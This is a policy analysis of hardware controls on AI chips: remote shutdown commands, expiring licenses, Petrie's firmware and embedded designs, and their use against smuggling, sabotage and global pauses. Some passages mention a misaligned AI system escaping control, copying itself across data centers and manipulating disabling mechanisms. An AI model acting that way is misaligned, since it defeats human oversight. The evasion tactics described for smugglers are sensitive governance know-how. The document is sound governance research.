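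Suppose an authority sends shutdown commands to two groups of chips. A smuggler keeps 2,400 chips offline, except for 50 that an employee carelessly connected to the internet. A law-abiding cloud company has 100,000 chips, 95 percent of them online. The commands would stop about 2 percent of the smuggler's chips and 95 percent of the cloud company's.

Real proportions would differ, but the reason for the gap would remain. A smuggler knows from the start that someone may try to stop the chips. Keeping them offline is inconvenient but possible, because the smuggler can move training data and finished models on disks. The cloud company has to stay online because it sells access over the internet. A rival state could isolate its military clusters in advance, but its commercial clouds would stay exposed.

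A remote shutdown command works better as a weapon than as an enforcement tool, at least the first time, before owners learn to block the channel that carries it. It suits a government planning a surprise attack but does little for a regulator, who needs a tool that keeps working.

A regulator would still want such a command in some cases. If a cloud company's customer started training a forbidden model, a command could stop the chips within minutes, wherever the customer was. But the cloud company could suspend the customer's account instead. Ansari rates that control as deployable now, whereas remote disablement still needs research and development. Sastry and colleagues worry that cloud companies, which profit from granting access, will be too generous with it. They suggest that regulators make the decisions and the companies carry them out, which requires a law but no new chip.

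Officials who can enter a data center can also cut its power. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests disconnecting both the main and backup supplies, which outsiders could probably confirm from the site's power draw or perhaps by thermal imaging. If the building also houses computers not used for AI, staff could unplug only the AI servers while inspectors watched through cameras. A remote command would be quicker, but its main advantage is that it works where officials have no right of entry and the operator won't cooperate, usually in another country. It is hardest to tell enforcement from sabotage in that situation.

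People who rent computing can lose access without a command to the chips. *The Closing Window* recommends that governments restrict small buyers' direct purchases of chips and offer them cloud access instead, so that the hardware stays in a few large, trackable data centers. Regulators would then have less need for a disable command, because a few operators could cut off most users. But a country that rented all its computing from foreign companies would be as exposed to a cutoff as one whose chips could be disabled remotely.

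Theft is a more promising use. If thieves took 200 GPUs from a connected site, the owner could report the device numbers and ask the authority to disable them. The remote lock on the harvesters stolen from Melitopol apparently worked this way. The authority would hold the commands until a new user first connected a stolen GPU to the service, and the GPU would then stop working. Honest buyers of second-hand hardware would soon discover the problem, so the chips would be harder to sell. A buyer who intended to stay offline would be unaffected, and might pay less for them.

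Supporters of such a switch compare it to the features that let people find or erase a lost phone. Nvidia rejects the comparison because those are optional software features that the user controls. Nvidia has a commercial interest in avoiding a mandatory switch, but the distinction is sound. An owner who asks for a stolen chip to be disabled has consented, while a mandatory switch could be used without the owner's consent because the owner's government has quarreled with Washington.

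A shutdown command may be easiest to justify against an AI system that has escaped its developers' control and is copying itself between data centers. Such a system needs a network to spread, so the machines that matter most are connected, and a delay of minutes could matter. Sastry and colleagues think remote enforcement might be justified where speed is especially valuable, but they warn that a misaligned AI system (one pursuing goals its developers did not intend) could manipulate the disabling mechanism itself.

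### What a thief could do with the command key

Petrie notes that a thief with a stolen license key could produce unlimited valid licenses and defeat the controls. Everyone's chips would keep running, whereas a thief with a stolen command key could stop the chips of every owner who had obeyed the rules and stayed connected.

The thief would still need a way to deliver the messages, such as the authority's own command service. The Viasat attackers found a comparable route through the company's management network. Once the messages arrived, the chips would accept them because their signatures would be genuine. Nvidia is referring to this danger when it calls kill switches single points of failure.

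Criminals who stole the key could demand a ransom. Worse, a third country could use it to halt a rival power's chips during a crisis and let the United States take the blame. The victim's engineers would find valid American signatures on the commands. American officials would have no quick way to prove that someone had stolen the key, and they would deny ordering the attack whether or not they had done so.

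Recovery could be slow. The authority could send "on" commands, but the thief could answer with more "off" commands until owners installed firmware with a new public key. On current Nvidia servers, owners would have to update each machine and cycle its power. Halted chips would also need to accept new firmware, so a safe design has to keep the parts that install it running.

Electricity companies face a similar risk with smart meters that can disconnect a customer remotely. *Delay Makes a Difference* (2013) describes the fear that attackers could cause costly blackouts, or disturb the grid's frequency by switching many meters off and on. Data centers also draw enough power for a sudden shutdown to affect the grid. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so halting 100,000 at full load would cut demand by up to about 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment.

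Petrie recommends storing license keys in hardware security modules (tamper-resistant devices that sign messages without revealing the key) and using different keys for different batches of chips. Both measures would help with command keys too. With 20 equal batches, one stolen key would work on only 5 percent of the chips. But if the authority kept all 20 keys in the same vault, a thief might take them all.

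### Consent, signatures, notice and delay

Designers could require the owner's consent. The chip would hold a second public key, belonging to its owner, and ignore any disable command without the owner's signature. As long as the owner guarded the key, this would keep the anti-theft feature and prevent others from using the command as a weapon. It would also prevent a regulator from stopping an owner who broke the rules. If the owner instead gave consent once, in the sales contract, the regulator could act, but the authority that issues disable commands could also use them for any other purpose, including as a weapon. That authority might be a chipmaker rather than a government. Sastry and colleagues mention that chipmakers could use remote enforcement to punish breaches of their own terms of service.

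A second safeguard is to require signatures from several independent parties. If one of them refuses to sign a disable command, or fails to respond, the chip keeps running, whereas a chip that needs a signed license would eventually stop. Each additional signer therefore makes a mass shutdown by command harder, although it also slows the response to an emergency. Ansari reports that there are concepts for spreading the authority to disable chips across several jurisdictions, but no detailed designs.

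Public notice would make secret use difficult. Each command could go into a public log, and the chip could reject any command without the log operator's signature showing that it had been recorded. The owner and every other customer and government would see the order. A supplier could no longer blame a technical fault, as Zelensky said SpaceX did when Starshield slowed down. Notice after the fact would be enough for this purpose, but it would not give the owner time to prepare.

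If a chip keeps running for, say, 14 days after accepting a shutdown command, a government can't use the command to knock out a rival's computing in the first hour of a war. The delay also gives the owner time to finish urgent work, appeal, or discover that the command is a forgery. The chip itself must enforce the delay, because the issuing authority's promise to wait would be unreliable in a war and would not bind someone who stole the key. The chip must also keep its own time, because an owner who could set the clock could postpone the shutdown forever.

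Delaying the shutdown makes enforcement 14 days slower, which would give a rule-breaker who had carelessly stayed connected time to move the work elsewhere. The authority might also withdraw the order during the delay, and that message might not reach the chip. To guard against this, the chip could require a second, confirming command on day 14 and keep running without it. That protects an honest owner whose network has failed, but it also lets a dishonest one escape by disconnecting.

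A daily limit on disable commands would avoid much of this problem. Suppose the log's operator signs at most 500 commands a day, each for one chip, and chips refuse commands without that signature. The authority could then stop 200 stolen GPUs the same day and 2,400 in five days, if they were connected, but stopping a national fleet of 100,000 would take 200 days. Someone who stole only the command key would face the same limit. The limit would fail if the log's operator worked for the government that wanted the shutdown, and it would make shutdown too slow to stop an AI system spreading through thousands of machines.

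These safeguards would probably be implemented in firmware, so an update could remove them unless the owner was able to decline it. Nvidia's customers can decline updates today, but they couldn't under the CNAS design.

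## Licenses that expire unless they are renewed

An owner can block a disable command by unplugging the network cable, but a chip with an expiring license stops working unless the owner gets a renewal from the authority. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* calls expiry the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

A licensed chip works like a dead man's switch, the handle or pedal that brakes a train if the driver stops pressing it. The chip stops working unless the license authority keeps renewing its license, so a government that wants to disable it only has to withhold renewal. James Petrie has published two such designs in enough detail to analyze, one that needs only new firmware and one that needs new circuits.

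### Counting clock cycles in firmware

Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using a Firmware-Based Design*, looked for the simplest licensing system that a manufacturer could deliver as an update. The license is a small file, signed with the regulator's private key, that contains the chip's number, a license number, and an allowance in clock cycles. A clock cycle is one tick of the timer that paces a processor's work. Petrie's example license allows 10¹⁵ cycles, which would last 7.7 days on a chip running at 1.5 billion cycles per second and 5.8 days on one running at 2 billion.

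Suppose the Jakarta company loads license number 12 onto its H100. Whenever the chip starts, or an allowance runs out, the firmware looks in the chip's permanent memory for a usable license. It checks four things:

- The chip number in the file matches its own.
- The license number is higher than that of any license it has already used.
- The allowance is a sensible figure, and not, for example, a negative one.
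- The signature fits the regulator's public key, which is stored in the firmware.

If the license passes, the firmware records number 12 as used and then adds 10¹⁵ cycles to its meter. If the firmware topped up the meter first, an owner might cut the power before it recorded the number, and then use the same license again.

The meter counts down while the chip runs. At zero the chip halts, checks for another license, and resumes if it finds one. Otherwise it reports that it has no license and does not compute until someone loads one. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, consider stopping a whole chip too blunt and propose slowing it by degrees.

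Petrie chose clock cycles because they closely track how long a chip has been in use and every AI chip can count them. A chip has several clocks, so the firmware can compare them to detect tampering. If the clocks don't match, the chip would discard the rest of its allowance. An honest owner whose chip has a faulty clock could lose up to a week of computing.

The regulator would decide who gets licenses and sign them, and the chipmaker could distribute the files from its existing servers. Sastry and colleagues suggest a similar division of labor. The owner of an offline site could email a list of chip numbers to the regulator and carry the licenses in on a disk. The chip checks only the signature, so anyone can deliver the file. A chipmaker that refused to pass licenses on would cause inconvenience, but only the holder of the regulator's key could stop the chips.

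The hardest part is keeping a permanent record on the chip of which licenses it has used. Ordinary flash memory is unsafe because an owner could copy its contents, use a license, and put the old contents back. Petrie suggests microscopic fuses, which the chip can blow but cannot restore. O'Gara and colleagues describe a similar method, with one fuse for each license.

A chip already on the market may have only tens or hundreds of unused fuses. With 100 fuses and weekly licenses, it would run out in less than two years. Petrie proposes making each license larger. To last five years on 100 fuses, the chip would need licenses of at least 18 days, and longer ones if it ever restarted with a license partly used. The hardware therefore limits how short a license can be, and so how quickly a refusal to renew can take effect.

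Petrie estimated that engineers could build a proof of concept in three months and a sturdier version in six. Two years later, Ansari still listed hardware-enforced licensing among the mechanisms without working prototypes.

### Thousands of small locks

One flaw in licensing firmware can unlock every chip that runs the same version. Petrie's 2025 embedded design moves the lock into the circuits. Each chip would contain thousands of "security blocks", small circuits scattered among those that do the computing. Every block does a simple but essential job, such as adding numbers or routing data, until its allowance reaches zero. To use the chip without permission, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them.

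When the chip powers on, every block starts with an allowance of zero and generates a random 128-bit challenge (a nonce). The chip collects the challenges, and the owner sends them to the authority. If the authority approves, it signs each challenge and sends the signatures back. Each block checks its signature against a public key wired into the circuit and, if the signature is valid, adds a set amount to its allowance. The block then subtracts one for every operation it performs. The owner has to repeat the exchange before the allowance runs out.

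Each reply works for only one challenge, so the block doesn't need permanent memory to keep track of old licenses. An attacker who had saved old replies could reuse one only if the block repeated a challenge. Even after a million chips had renewed twice a day for five years, the odds of a new challenge matching an old one would be less than 1 in 10²⁴.

The blocks would take up very little space. A compact circuit for checking signatures has about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors at four per gate, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. Ten thousand blocks would use 400 million transistors, which is 0.5 percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

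The main drawbacks are that chip designers would have to fit the blocks into an already crowded layout, that a flaw in the blocks could stop a chip whose owner had a valid license, and that manufacturers could not add the blocks to chips they had already sold. Ansari also points out that the blocks are spread across the chip with no tamper-proof boundary to protect them.

Each renewal would send about 10 kilobytes of data out of the chip. Renewing 100,000 chips would therefore send out about a gigabyte, which fits on a memory stick. Petrie still expects owners of isolated data centers to worry about leaks. That worry is reasonable, because random numbers look just like encrypted data, so an inspector could not easily tell whether a challenge contained stolen secrets.

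### How quickly a fleet would stop

Suppose the authority stops signing licenses for one country on day 0. Each license lasts L days of continuous running, expiry dates are spread evenly, and every chip has spare licenses worth R days. No chip stops before day R. Between day R and day R + L, the share of the fleet that has stopped by day t is

(t − R) / L

After day R + L, the whole fleet has stopped. This assumes that the chips run constantly and never lose power.

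If a government stops renewing 90-day licenses for a fleet of 100,000 chips, and their expiry dates are evenly spread, an owner with no reserve loses about 1,100 chips a day. About 15,600 have stopped by day 14, half by day 45, and all by day 90. With a 180-day reserve, the owner loses nothing until day 180, and the last chips run until day 270. Refusing renewal would do very little to help a government win a three-week crisis, except as a threat.

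The owner would also notice the refusal long before it did serious damage. The chips use up about 1,100 licenses a day, so an owner who replaces licenses as they are used would normally receive that many new ones each day. If none came for a day, the authority's servers might be down. After a week, the owner's government would have to assume that the authority was withholding them deliberately.

An authority planning an attack might shorten each new license a little so that they all expired in the same week. The owner could detect this by reading the allowance in each license file, but would have trouble doing anything about it. The authority could also align the expiry dates years in advance by requiring every customer to renew on the first day of each quarter, supposedly for administrative convenience. A cautious buyer should therefore want chips that accept only licenses of a standard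 length, and a contract that spreads out the renewal dates.

If renewal is refused, both designs limit how much more computing an owner can do but leave the owner some control over when to do it. In the firmware design, an unopened license keeps indefinitely, so an owner could switch off part of the fleet and save its spare licenses for later. In the embedded design, the blocks subtract from a chip's allowance only when it performs operations, so an idle chip keeps its allowance as long as the power stays on. An owner who expected a long war could stop serving chatbots on the first day and save the allowance for military work.

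*The Closing Window* recommends requiring chips to prove their location to function. Such chips would give much less warning. Typically, a chip would exchange messages with a server in a known place, and the delay would show roughly how far away the chip was. If the chip had to pass this test every hour, L would be one hour. R would be zero, because a chip cannot prove today where it will be next month. Whoever ran the servers could stop a chip by not answering it.

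*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that chips could send their requests anonymously, so the operator would not know which ones to ignore, or could accept answers from several countries' servers. Anonymity would fail if the operator refused to answer anonymous requests. Using several countries' servers seems the stronger protection, since all of them would have to refuse in order to disable a chip.

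### What the same delay gives a smuggler

Suppose the authority learns that a shell company has diverted 2,400 chips and immediately stops renewing their licenses. If each license lasts L days and the reserve covers R days, the chips will run for another R + L/2 days on average and R + L days at most. With 90-day licenses, the average is 45 days with no reserve and 225 days with a 180-day reserve.

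A smuggled chip runs, on average, for as long as it takes to stop half of a rival's fleet (third column below).

| License length and reserve | Share of a rival's fleet stopped by day 14 | Days until half the fleet has stopped, and average running time of a smuggled chip | Days until the last chip stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days, no reserve | 100% | 3.5 | 7 |
| 7 days, 30-day reserve | 0% | 33.5 | 37 |
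| 90 days, no reserve | 16% | 45 | 90 |
| 90 days, 180-day reserve | 0% | 225 | 270 |

Giving the owner more warning also gives smugglers more time, but some combinations of license length and reserve are better than others. Weekly licenses with a 30-day reserve guarantee the owner a full month with every chip running, and they stop the last smuggled chip after 37 days. With 90-day licenses and no reserve, the owner starts losing chips on the first day without renewals, and the last smuggled chip stops only after 90 days. If a treaty is meant to guarantee a certain amount of notice, a short license with a limited reserve can provide it while giving smugglers less time. The disadvantage is that the owner loses the whole fleet within a week once the reserve runs out. Weekly licenses would also use up the fuses in an existing chip faster.

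How much delay a regulator can accept depends on the purpose of the license. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends periodic authorization as an imperfect safeguard that would make stolen and smuggled chips less useful in the long run. O'Gara and colleagues assume that an AI chip stays in service for about three years. An average delay of 33.5 days would let a smuggler use the chip for about 3 percent of that time, which would hardly make smuggling worthwhile. A delay of 225 days would allow about 20 percent. But even 33.5 days would be too long to stop a dangerous training run that would finish in three weeks.

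Thieves are easier to stop than smugglers because thieves have to unplug the chips. In the firmware design, a chip that loses power also loses the rest of its current license. If the owner keeps the spare licenses in a safe at another site, stolen chips are useless once they are unplugged. In the embedded design, stolen chips need a new signature before they will work. An owner could therefore keep six months of spare licenses without giving thieves six months of computing.

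A smuggler who bought the chips through a shell company is in a better position than a thief. The shell company is the registered owner and holds the spare licenses, so it can ship them with the chips. Under the embedded design, the chips would need a fresh signature after the move, but the shell company could forward their challenges to the authority, which would have no reason to refuse until someone discovered the diversion.

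### Stockpiles as cheating and as insurance

Petrie's 2024 paper lists license stockpiling among the attacks on the system, because an owner with a stockpile can keep working after the regulator stops approving licenses. Before issuing more licenses, the regulator could require a signed report from the chip showing that it had used its earlier ones. O'Gara and colleagues suggest another defense, a secure clock inside the chip that keeps the real date, so that the chip can reject expired licenses. Either measure would reduce the stockpile almost to zero.

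An owner who distrusts the authority wants a reserve of licenses because it would keep the chips running if the authority stopped issuing new ones, and the regulator wants to prevent a reserve for the same reason. A regulator may suspect that a company with six months of stored licenses is preparing to break the rules. A government that depends on foreign chips would keep those licenses as it would keep an oil reserve, in case a supplier cut it off.

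A treaty could set a limit that both sides could check, such as a 30-day reserve of licenses for every country. Signed reports from the chips could show that no country had more. The authority would have to supply the full 30 days, and the owner could see at once if it did not. A fixed reserve is much easier to negotiate than a promise never to refuse a renewal, though whether a regulator would agree to give up a month of enforcement is a political question.

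Reserves also make an arms-control agreement harder to verify. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) describes a case in which a government says that it has lost some of its chips, and other governments suspect that it is running them in a secret data center. If the authority could show that it was denying licenses to those chips, trust might return. With 90-day licenses and a 180-day reserve, however, the other governments might have to wait 270 days to be sure that the chips had stopped. The authority would also have to prove that it had not secretly signed new licenses. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that this is harder than proving that a license exists, because the license itself is the evidence.

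A reserve of licenses may be worth less than it appears if the firmware can expire too. Aarne and Petrie propose international rules that reach chips as firmware updates, each with a limited lifetime, perhaps one month for the earliest versions and three months for later ones. A chip not updated in time would lock or fall back to more restrictive rules. With a three-month lifetime, an owner with 180 days of spare licenses would have at most three months of full use. If the lifetime ran from the day of release, every chip with that version would stop on the same day, even if the owner had staggered the licenses.

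New firmware could also make a reserve of licenses useless. In Petrie's firmware design, an update that replaced the regulator's public key would make the chip reject every license the owner had stored. An owner who can decline updates can protect the reserve, but if the firmware expires, the owner would have to accept the update or lose the use of the chip. A buyer who negotiates over licenses should therefore ask for firmware that lasts at least as long as the reserve.

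### When the power fails

A power cut affects the two designs very differently. In the firmware design, the chip loses its partly used license but can open a spare one when it restarts. Suppose each of 100,000 chips has one 90-day license in use and two in storage. The authority refuses to renew, and then a blackout hits every site. When the power returns, each chip opens a spare license. The fleet now has 180 days left, and every chip will stop at about the same time. In a second blackout, each chip would lose another license, and a third would stop the fleet.

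Three short blackouts could therefore destroy up to nine months of licenses. The owner would lose less if the same reserve were divided into weekly licenses, because each blackout would then destroy at most a week, though weekly licenses need more fuses.

Another remedy is to save the meter reading when the power fails. O'Gara and colleagues describe a counter with a small capacitor that stores just enough electricity to copy the count into permanent memory. The chip would then restart with its remaining allowance. Petrie warns that an outsider must not be able to write to that memory, or an owner could refill the meter.

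In the embedded design, an owner cannot keep a reserve that survives a power cut. Signed replies cannot be stored for later use, because the blocks issue new challenges after every restart. If the authority agreed, an owner could load several replies into a running chip and build up a large allowance, but even an allowance of 180 days would reset to zero when the power went off. If the authority then refused to sign new replies, the owner would have no grace period.

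Data centers have batteries and generators, so an attacker would have to disable those as well, perhaps by hacking the building's power controls or bombing its electrical equipment. A state that could do this could already stop the data center for a while, but the license requirement would prolong the shutdown. Ordinary chips start working again when the electricity returns, but licensed chips of the embedded kind would stay off until the authority signed new replies. A five-minute power cut could therefore stop the chips for months, even if the attack destroyed none of them.

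Even without an attack, ordinary restarts would gradually reduce the number of working chips. Owners restart chips to repair servers, recover from crashes and install firmware. If 1 percent of the chips restart each day, restarts alone would stop about 13 percent of a fleet with embedded blocks over 14 days of refusal. With 90-day licenses and no reserve, expiry and restarts together would stop about 27 percent in that time, compared with 16 percent from expiry alone. The owner could postpone maintenance, but would then run the remaining chips without security fixes.

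Even an authority that wanted to help might have trouble reaching the chips after a blackout. Petrie suggests guarding against network failures with licenses that last for days, and with satellite links or couriers as a backup, but long licenses help only the chips that stay on. If a blackout also cut the network, a courier would have to carry the chips' new challenges to the authority and bring back the replies before anyone could resume work.

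Manufacturers could avoid much of this problem by using another kind of block that Petrie sketches, which doesn't need random numbers. Its challenge combines the block's own number with a counter stored in antifuses, tiny components that the chip can set permanently. Daily licenses for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses per block. Petrie offers this version as protection against faulty random number generators, but it would also help owners because the counter's next values are predictable. The authority could sign months of replies in advance, and the owner could use them after a blackout.

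A reserve would survive a blackout only if the manufacturer used predictable challenges in all the blocks, or in enough of them that the chip could work without the rest. If thousands of blocks still used random challenges, the chip would need fresh replies after every restart. Firmware licensing can have the same weakness as the embedded design. For chips without enough secure memory, Petrie describes a version that requests a new approval each time the chip starts. A buyer therefore needs to know whether the chip will accept a license that the authority signed before the chip was switched on.

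### A pause and an attack use the same refusal

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a system for halting the training of dangerously powerful AI models around the world. Part of the system is offline licensing, in which a national regulator or treaty body would give each chip a limited amount of computing and the owner would have to apply for more. Approval could be automatic in normal times. In an emergency, the authority would stop approving applications, and even chips without a network connection would stop once they had used up their allowance.

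The proposal also lets the authority refuse to renew an individual owner's license if a chip moves to a prohibited country, if its owner has links to a banned organization, or if the chip comes under new export controls. A government can introduce export controls on its own. If that government ran the licensing system, it could announce new controls on a rival and use the pause button against only that rival's chips.

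The authority would enforce a pause and carry out sabotage in the same way, by withholding signatures until the allowances run out and the chips stop. A pause would apply to every developer under an agreement that their governments had accepted, while sabotage would apply to one country against its will.

Long reserves would protect countries from sabotage, but they would slow a pause. With 90-day licenses and a 180-day reserve, a pause that began on January 1 would not stop any chips until the end of June, and the last ones would run until late September. Some developers would lose their chips weeks before others, and those whose chips still ran would have a reason to hurry. If one country had a 180-day reserve and its rival had none, a pause would give the first country a half-year lead. Governments that wanted both protection from sabotage and a workable pause would need equal reserves,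 short enough that the chips would stop before the danger arrived.

They could also pause chips without using individual licenses. Every chip would need a general renewal once a month, in addition to its own license, and the same signed message would work for all chips. To declare a pause, the authority would withhold the message. It could not use the general renewal to stop only a rival's chips, because its own chips would need the message too, and the rival could obtain a copy. The authority could still use individual licenses as a weapon, but it could issue them with a longer reserve without delaying a pause.

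Aarne and Petrie's proposal for expiring rule updates is similar, since the same rules would apply to everyone, but they identify several ways it could still go wrong. The rules could slow a type of chip that only one country used heavily. If negotiations over the next update failed, every chip would lock, including those of countries that had done nothing wrong. And a country that had secretly found a way around the lock on its own chips could refuse to sign the next update, which would lock everyone else's chips.

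Aarne and Petrie suggest that some of the countries should be able to extend the current rules when they cannot all agree on new ones. They also consider the opposite view, that every major power should have a veto because AI development affects everyone. A country that was falling behind could use its veto to make the leading countries slow down or share their technology. It could threaten to stop all AI development, but if its own chips obeyed the same rules, its own development would stop too.

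## What a chip does when its authorization runs out

Withholding a license or an update works as a weapon only because of how the chip responds when it doesn't receive one. Most of the designs described so far are fail-closed, meaning the chip stops working. The chip could instead slow down, keep doing only certain kinds of work, or run normally while someone records that the license has lapsed. These milder responses would make withholding licenses less useful to a hostile government, but they would also leave a smuggler with a more useful chip.

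### Why refusal and disconnection look alike

Suppose three owners' chip licenses run out on the same morning. One owner is a smuggler whose renewal the authority has refused. Another is a group of hospitals that cannot get its renewals because an enemy has cut the country's undersea cables. The third is an AI developer that unplugged its own cluster because renewal requires a signed usage report, which would reveal a forbidden training run.

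All three sets of chips have an allowance of zero and have received no file with a valid signature, so they will all respond in the way the designer chose for that situation. A fail-closed design would cut off the hospitals, while a fail-open design would let the smuggler and the developer keep using their chips.

Chips could be designed to keep working until they receive a signed refusal from the authority. But the owner controls what reaches the chip, as *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* points out, so the smuggler would delete the refusal. Alternatively, the chip could accept a third party's signed statement that the authority was unreachable in place of a license, but that third party would then be a second license authority.

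Even if a chip could detect that the authority had refused it authorization, it could not determine whether the refusal was justified. Better communications would help the hospitals but not a country that the authority had decided to cripple.

### Stopping or slowing the chip

Petrie's firmware and the security module that CNAS proposed both block an unlicensed chip completely, so someone who wants to cheat has to break the lock rather than just avoid licenses. A complete block also helps a hostile authority the most, because the victim has no computing left to ration once its last licenses run out.

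Ma and colleagues object that a full stop also disables harmless programs on the same chip. A weather service that ran its simulations on GPUs, for example, could no longer run them, even though they have nothing to do with AI. An authority that knew this might hesitate to refuse a renewal even when it had good reason to refuse.

If unlicensed chips fell to 1 percent of their performance, as in the RAND proposal that Ansari describes, 100,000 of them would be as fast as 1,000 licensed chips. A model that normally answers in ten seconds would take almost 17 minutes. That might be fast enough to translate intercepted documents overnight, but not for a conversation.

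Letting a chip run faster after its authorization runs out helps smugglers as well as a rival state that has been cut off. If the chip falls to a fraction f of its normal speed, the state keeps f of its computing, and a smuggler needs 1/f times as many chips to do the same work. At 1 percent, the smuggler needs 100 times as many, which makes smuggling pointless. At 20 percent, the state keeps a fifth of its computing for urgent work, but the smuggler needs only five times as many chips, which a rich buyer might pay for.

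Designers have more options if a chip can slow some kinds of work and not others. O'Gara and colleagues note that a chip could restrict only one capability, such as memory transfers. Ma and colleagues simulated this on an Nvidia A100, an older data-center GPU, running language models. A language model reads the prompt in a stage called prefill, then writes its answer piece by piece in a stage called decode. The researchers cut the associativity of the L2 cache, a store of data that all the chip's cores share, to an eighth, which shrank the cache in proportion. Prefill lost 80 percent of its speed and decode almost none. When they instead made the cache take eight times as long to respond, decode lost 80 percent of its speed and prefill almost none.

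The extra circuits would be tiny, and a change would take full effect in well under a millisecond. Ma and colleagues want to slow down an AI system that is escaping human control, and they simulated only models that had finished training. But training resembles prefill because both process data in large batches. If experiments on training confirmed the resemblance, a chip without a license might train very slowly but still answer users at a useful speed.

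### A baseline allowance

A baseline allowance is computing that a chip always permits, even without a license. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* compares it to a bill of rights, because it limits what the license authority can take away. The allowance could cover work too small in scale to be dangerous, or specific programs that authorities have approved in advance.

To enforce a limit on scale, chips need to determine how many others they are working with. O'Gara and colleagues describe two methods. A manufacturer could build a fixed pod of chips that exchange data quickly only with each other. Or each chip could carry a cryptographic identity, check the identities of the chips it communicates with, and refuse to exceed a set number. Connections out of the group also have to be slow, or the owner could join many small groups into a large cluster. Aarne and Petrie suggest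 setting the limit at roughly the amount of computing that malicious actors could get anyway, such as a small cluster of consumer chips.

Suppose the limit is 64 data-center chips per group. A rival state with 100,000 chips and no licenses could still run about 1,560 groups at full speed. It could not easily train a leading model, but it could serve any model that fits on 64 chips, which would be enough for most hospitals, companies and military planners to keep working. A lost training run matters little in a three-week crisis, so this allowance removes most of the effect that a sudden refusal to issue licenses could have.

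The authority could still hold back the rival's next generation of models. Aarne and Petrie expect that major states would not accept being shut out of frontier research indefinitely. But they think a baseline would make countries more willing to join a system in which others could outvote them.

Al Ramiah and colleagues want licensing to require fresh approval for training runs above a certain size, and a small-group allowance is compatible with that. Licensing with this allowance would be much less useful against smuggling, because a smuggler with 2,400 chips would have 37 groups of 64, enough to sell access to existing models or run stolen ones.

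O'Gara and colleagues warn that the smuggler might also train across the groups without breaking the lock on every chip, because a few tampered chips could carry averaged training updates from one group to another. Training methods that need less communication make this easier each year. One proposal, which grew out of a US government request for comment, would keep traffic outside an approved group below 1 gigabyte per second. Ansari finds no published analysis of what limit would prevent frontier training while permitting legitimate scientific computing.

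A regulator might want to shrink the groups as training methods improved, but an allowance does not protect anyone from the authority if the authority can shrink it. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* accepts that nobody could reliably fix loopholes in a baseline after the chips shipped. Aarne and Petrie consider such a baseline too difficult for early versions of the technology.

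### Recording the lapse

The mildest default is to record that a chip's authorization has lapsed and let the chip keep working normally. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for AI safety legislation, takes this approach to location checks. Its proposed software would help verify where a chip is, but the chip would keep working as designed even after somebody moved it.

If a chip keeps running after its authorization expires and only reports the lapse, an authority can't use the expiry to stop a rival's chips. A cheat keeps full use of the chips until somebody acts on the record, and can unplug them so that no report arrives. The regulator then can't tell from the silence whether a chip has been smuggled, broken or cut off. Unlike the chip, though, the regulator can investigate by telephoning the owner, checking whether neighboring sites went silent at the same time, or sending an inspector.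 If officials wrongly suspect a hospital, it gets an unnecessary visit, but its chips aren't shut down.

Suppose 2,400 chips at one address in Malaysia go offline in the same week, while the rest of the city stays online. The regulator would have good reason to inspect the site and block the owner's next order. But if the chips had already reached China, it could do nothing about them.

The table shows what a rival state and a smuggler would have left under each default, once all their licenses had run out.

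| Default | Rival state with 100,000 chips | Smuggler with 2,400 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Full stop | Nothing | Nothing |
| Throttling to 1 percent | The speed of 1,000 chips | The speed of 24 chips |
| Throttling to 20 percent | The speed of 20,000 chips | The speed of 480 chips |
| Full speed in groups of up to 64 | About 1,560 groups, with large training runs difficult | 37 groups, with large training runs difficult |
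| Lapse recorded only | Everything | Everything, until somebody seizes the chips |

### Activating a chip once

A designer could reduce the number of times a chip needs authorization instead of softening the default. A manufacturer could ship its chips locked and send the buyer a signed activation file for each one after delivery. When the chip received the file, it would blow a fuse and never need authorization again. The fuse should bypass the lock in hardware so that later firmware can't restore it.

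Thieves who hijacked a truckload of locked chips could not use them or easily sell them. But activation would not prevent later resale or smuggling. A shell company in Malaysia would receive its activation files like any other buyer, switch the chips on, and ship them to China. The manufacturer could require a location check at activation, but that would add little, because smugglers have already installed chips in a local data center to fool inspectors.

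A hostile government could refuse to activate new deliveries and boxed spares, but could not disable chips already in use. If chips last three years, as O'Gara and colleagues assume, the owner would normally replace about a third of the fleet each year. Without those replacements, the fleet would shrink at about the same rate as under an embargo, which the chipmaker's government can impose anyway.

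A compromise would be to require renewals for a chip's first year and then authorize it permanently. The authority could stop any smuggled chips it discovered within that year, though exposing a shell company often takes longer. If the owner replaced chips steadily, about a third of the fleet would be vulnerable to a cutoff at any given time.

### Permanent permission for named uses

Governments might agree that nobody should be able to switch off a hospital's computers. A chip cannot detect whether it is in a hospital, but it can check its own device number or the program it is about to run.

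If the authority permanently licensed a hospital's chips by device number, those chips could run anything. The hospital could sell them, or its government could seize them for a weapons laboratory. A government might also register a military data center as a hospital. Such exemptions need inspectors, and they protect only as many chips as the authority is willing to exempt.

Approving the program avoids some of these problems. An authority could sign a digital fingerprint of a particular model together with its safeguards, and every chip could run that exact model forever, even in a large cluster. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests approving common simulations in the same way. If authorities approved the most popular models, most chips that serve users could work without a license. Only developers would need one, so withholding licenses would stop development but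 not everyday use.

Smugglers could also run the approved models. The authority would lose its leverage over people who smuggle chips to sell access to popular models, but not over those who want to train new models or run stolen ones.

Permanent approval is also risky because people may not discover what a model can be used for until long after its release. The authority could not withdraw approval from a model that turned out to help people make weapons. And if a state could approve models on its own, it could exempt itself from an international agreement.

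The protection would also fade over time. A hospital that adapted an approved model to its own records would change the model's fingerprint and need a new approval. In a long dispute, a hostile authority could refuse to approve anything new, leaving the country with old models.

### Rules that can only loosen

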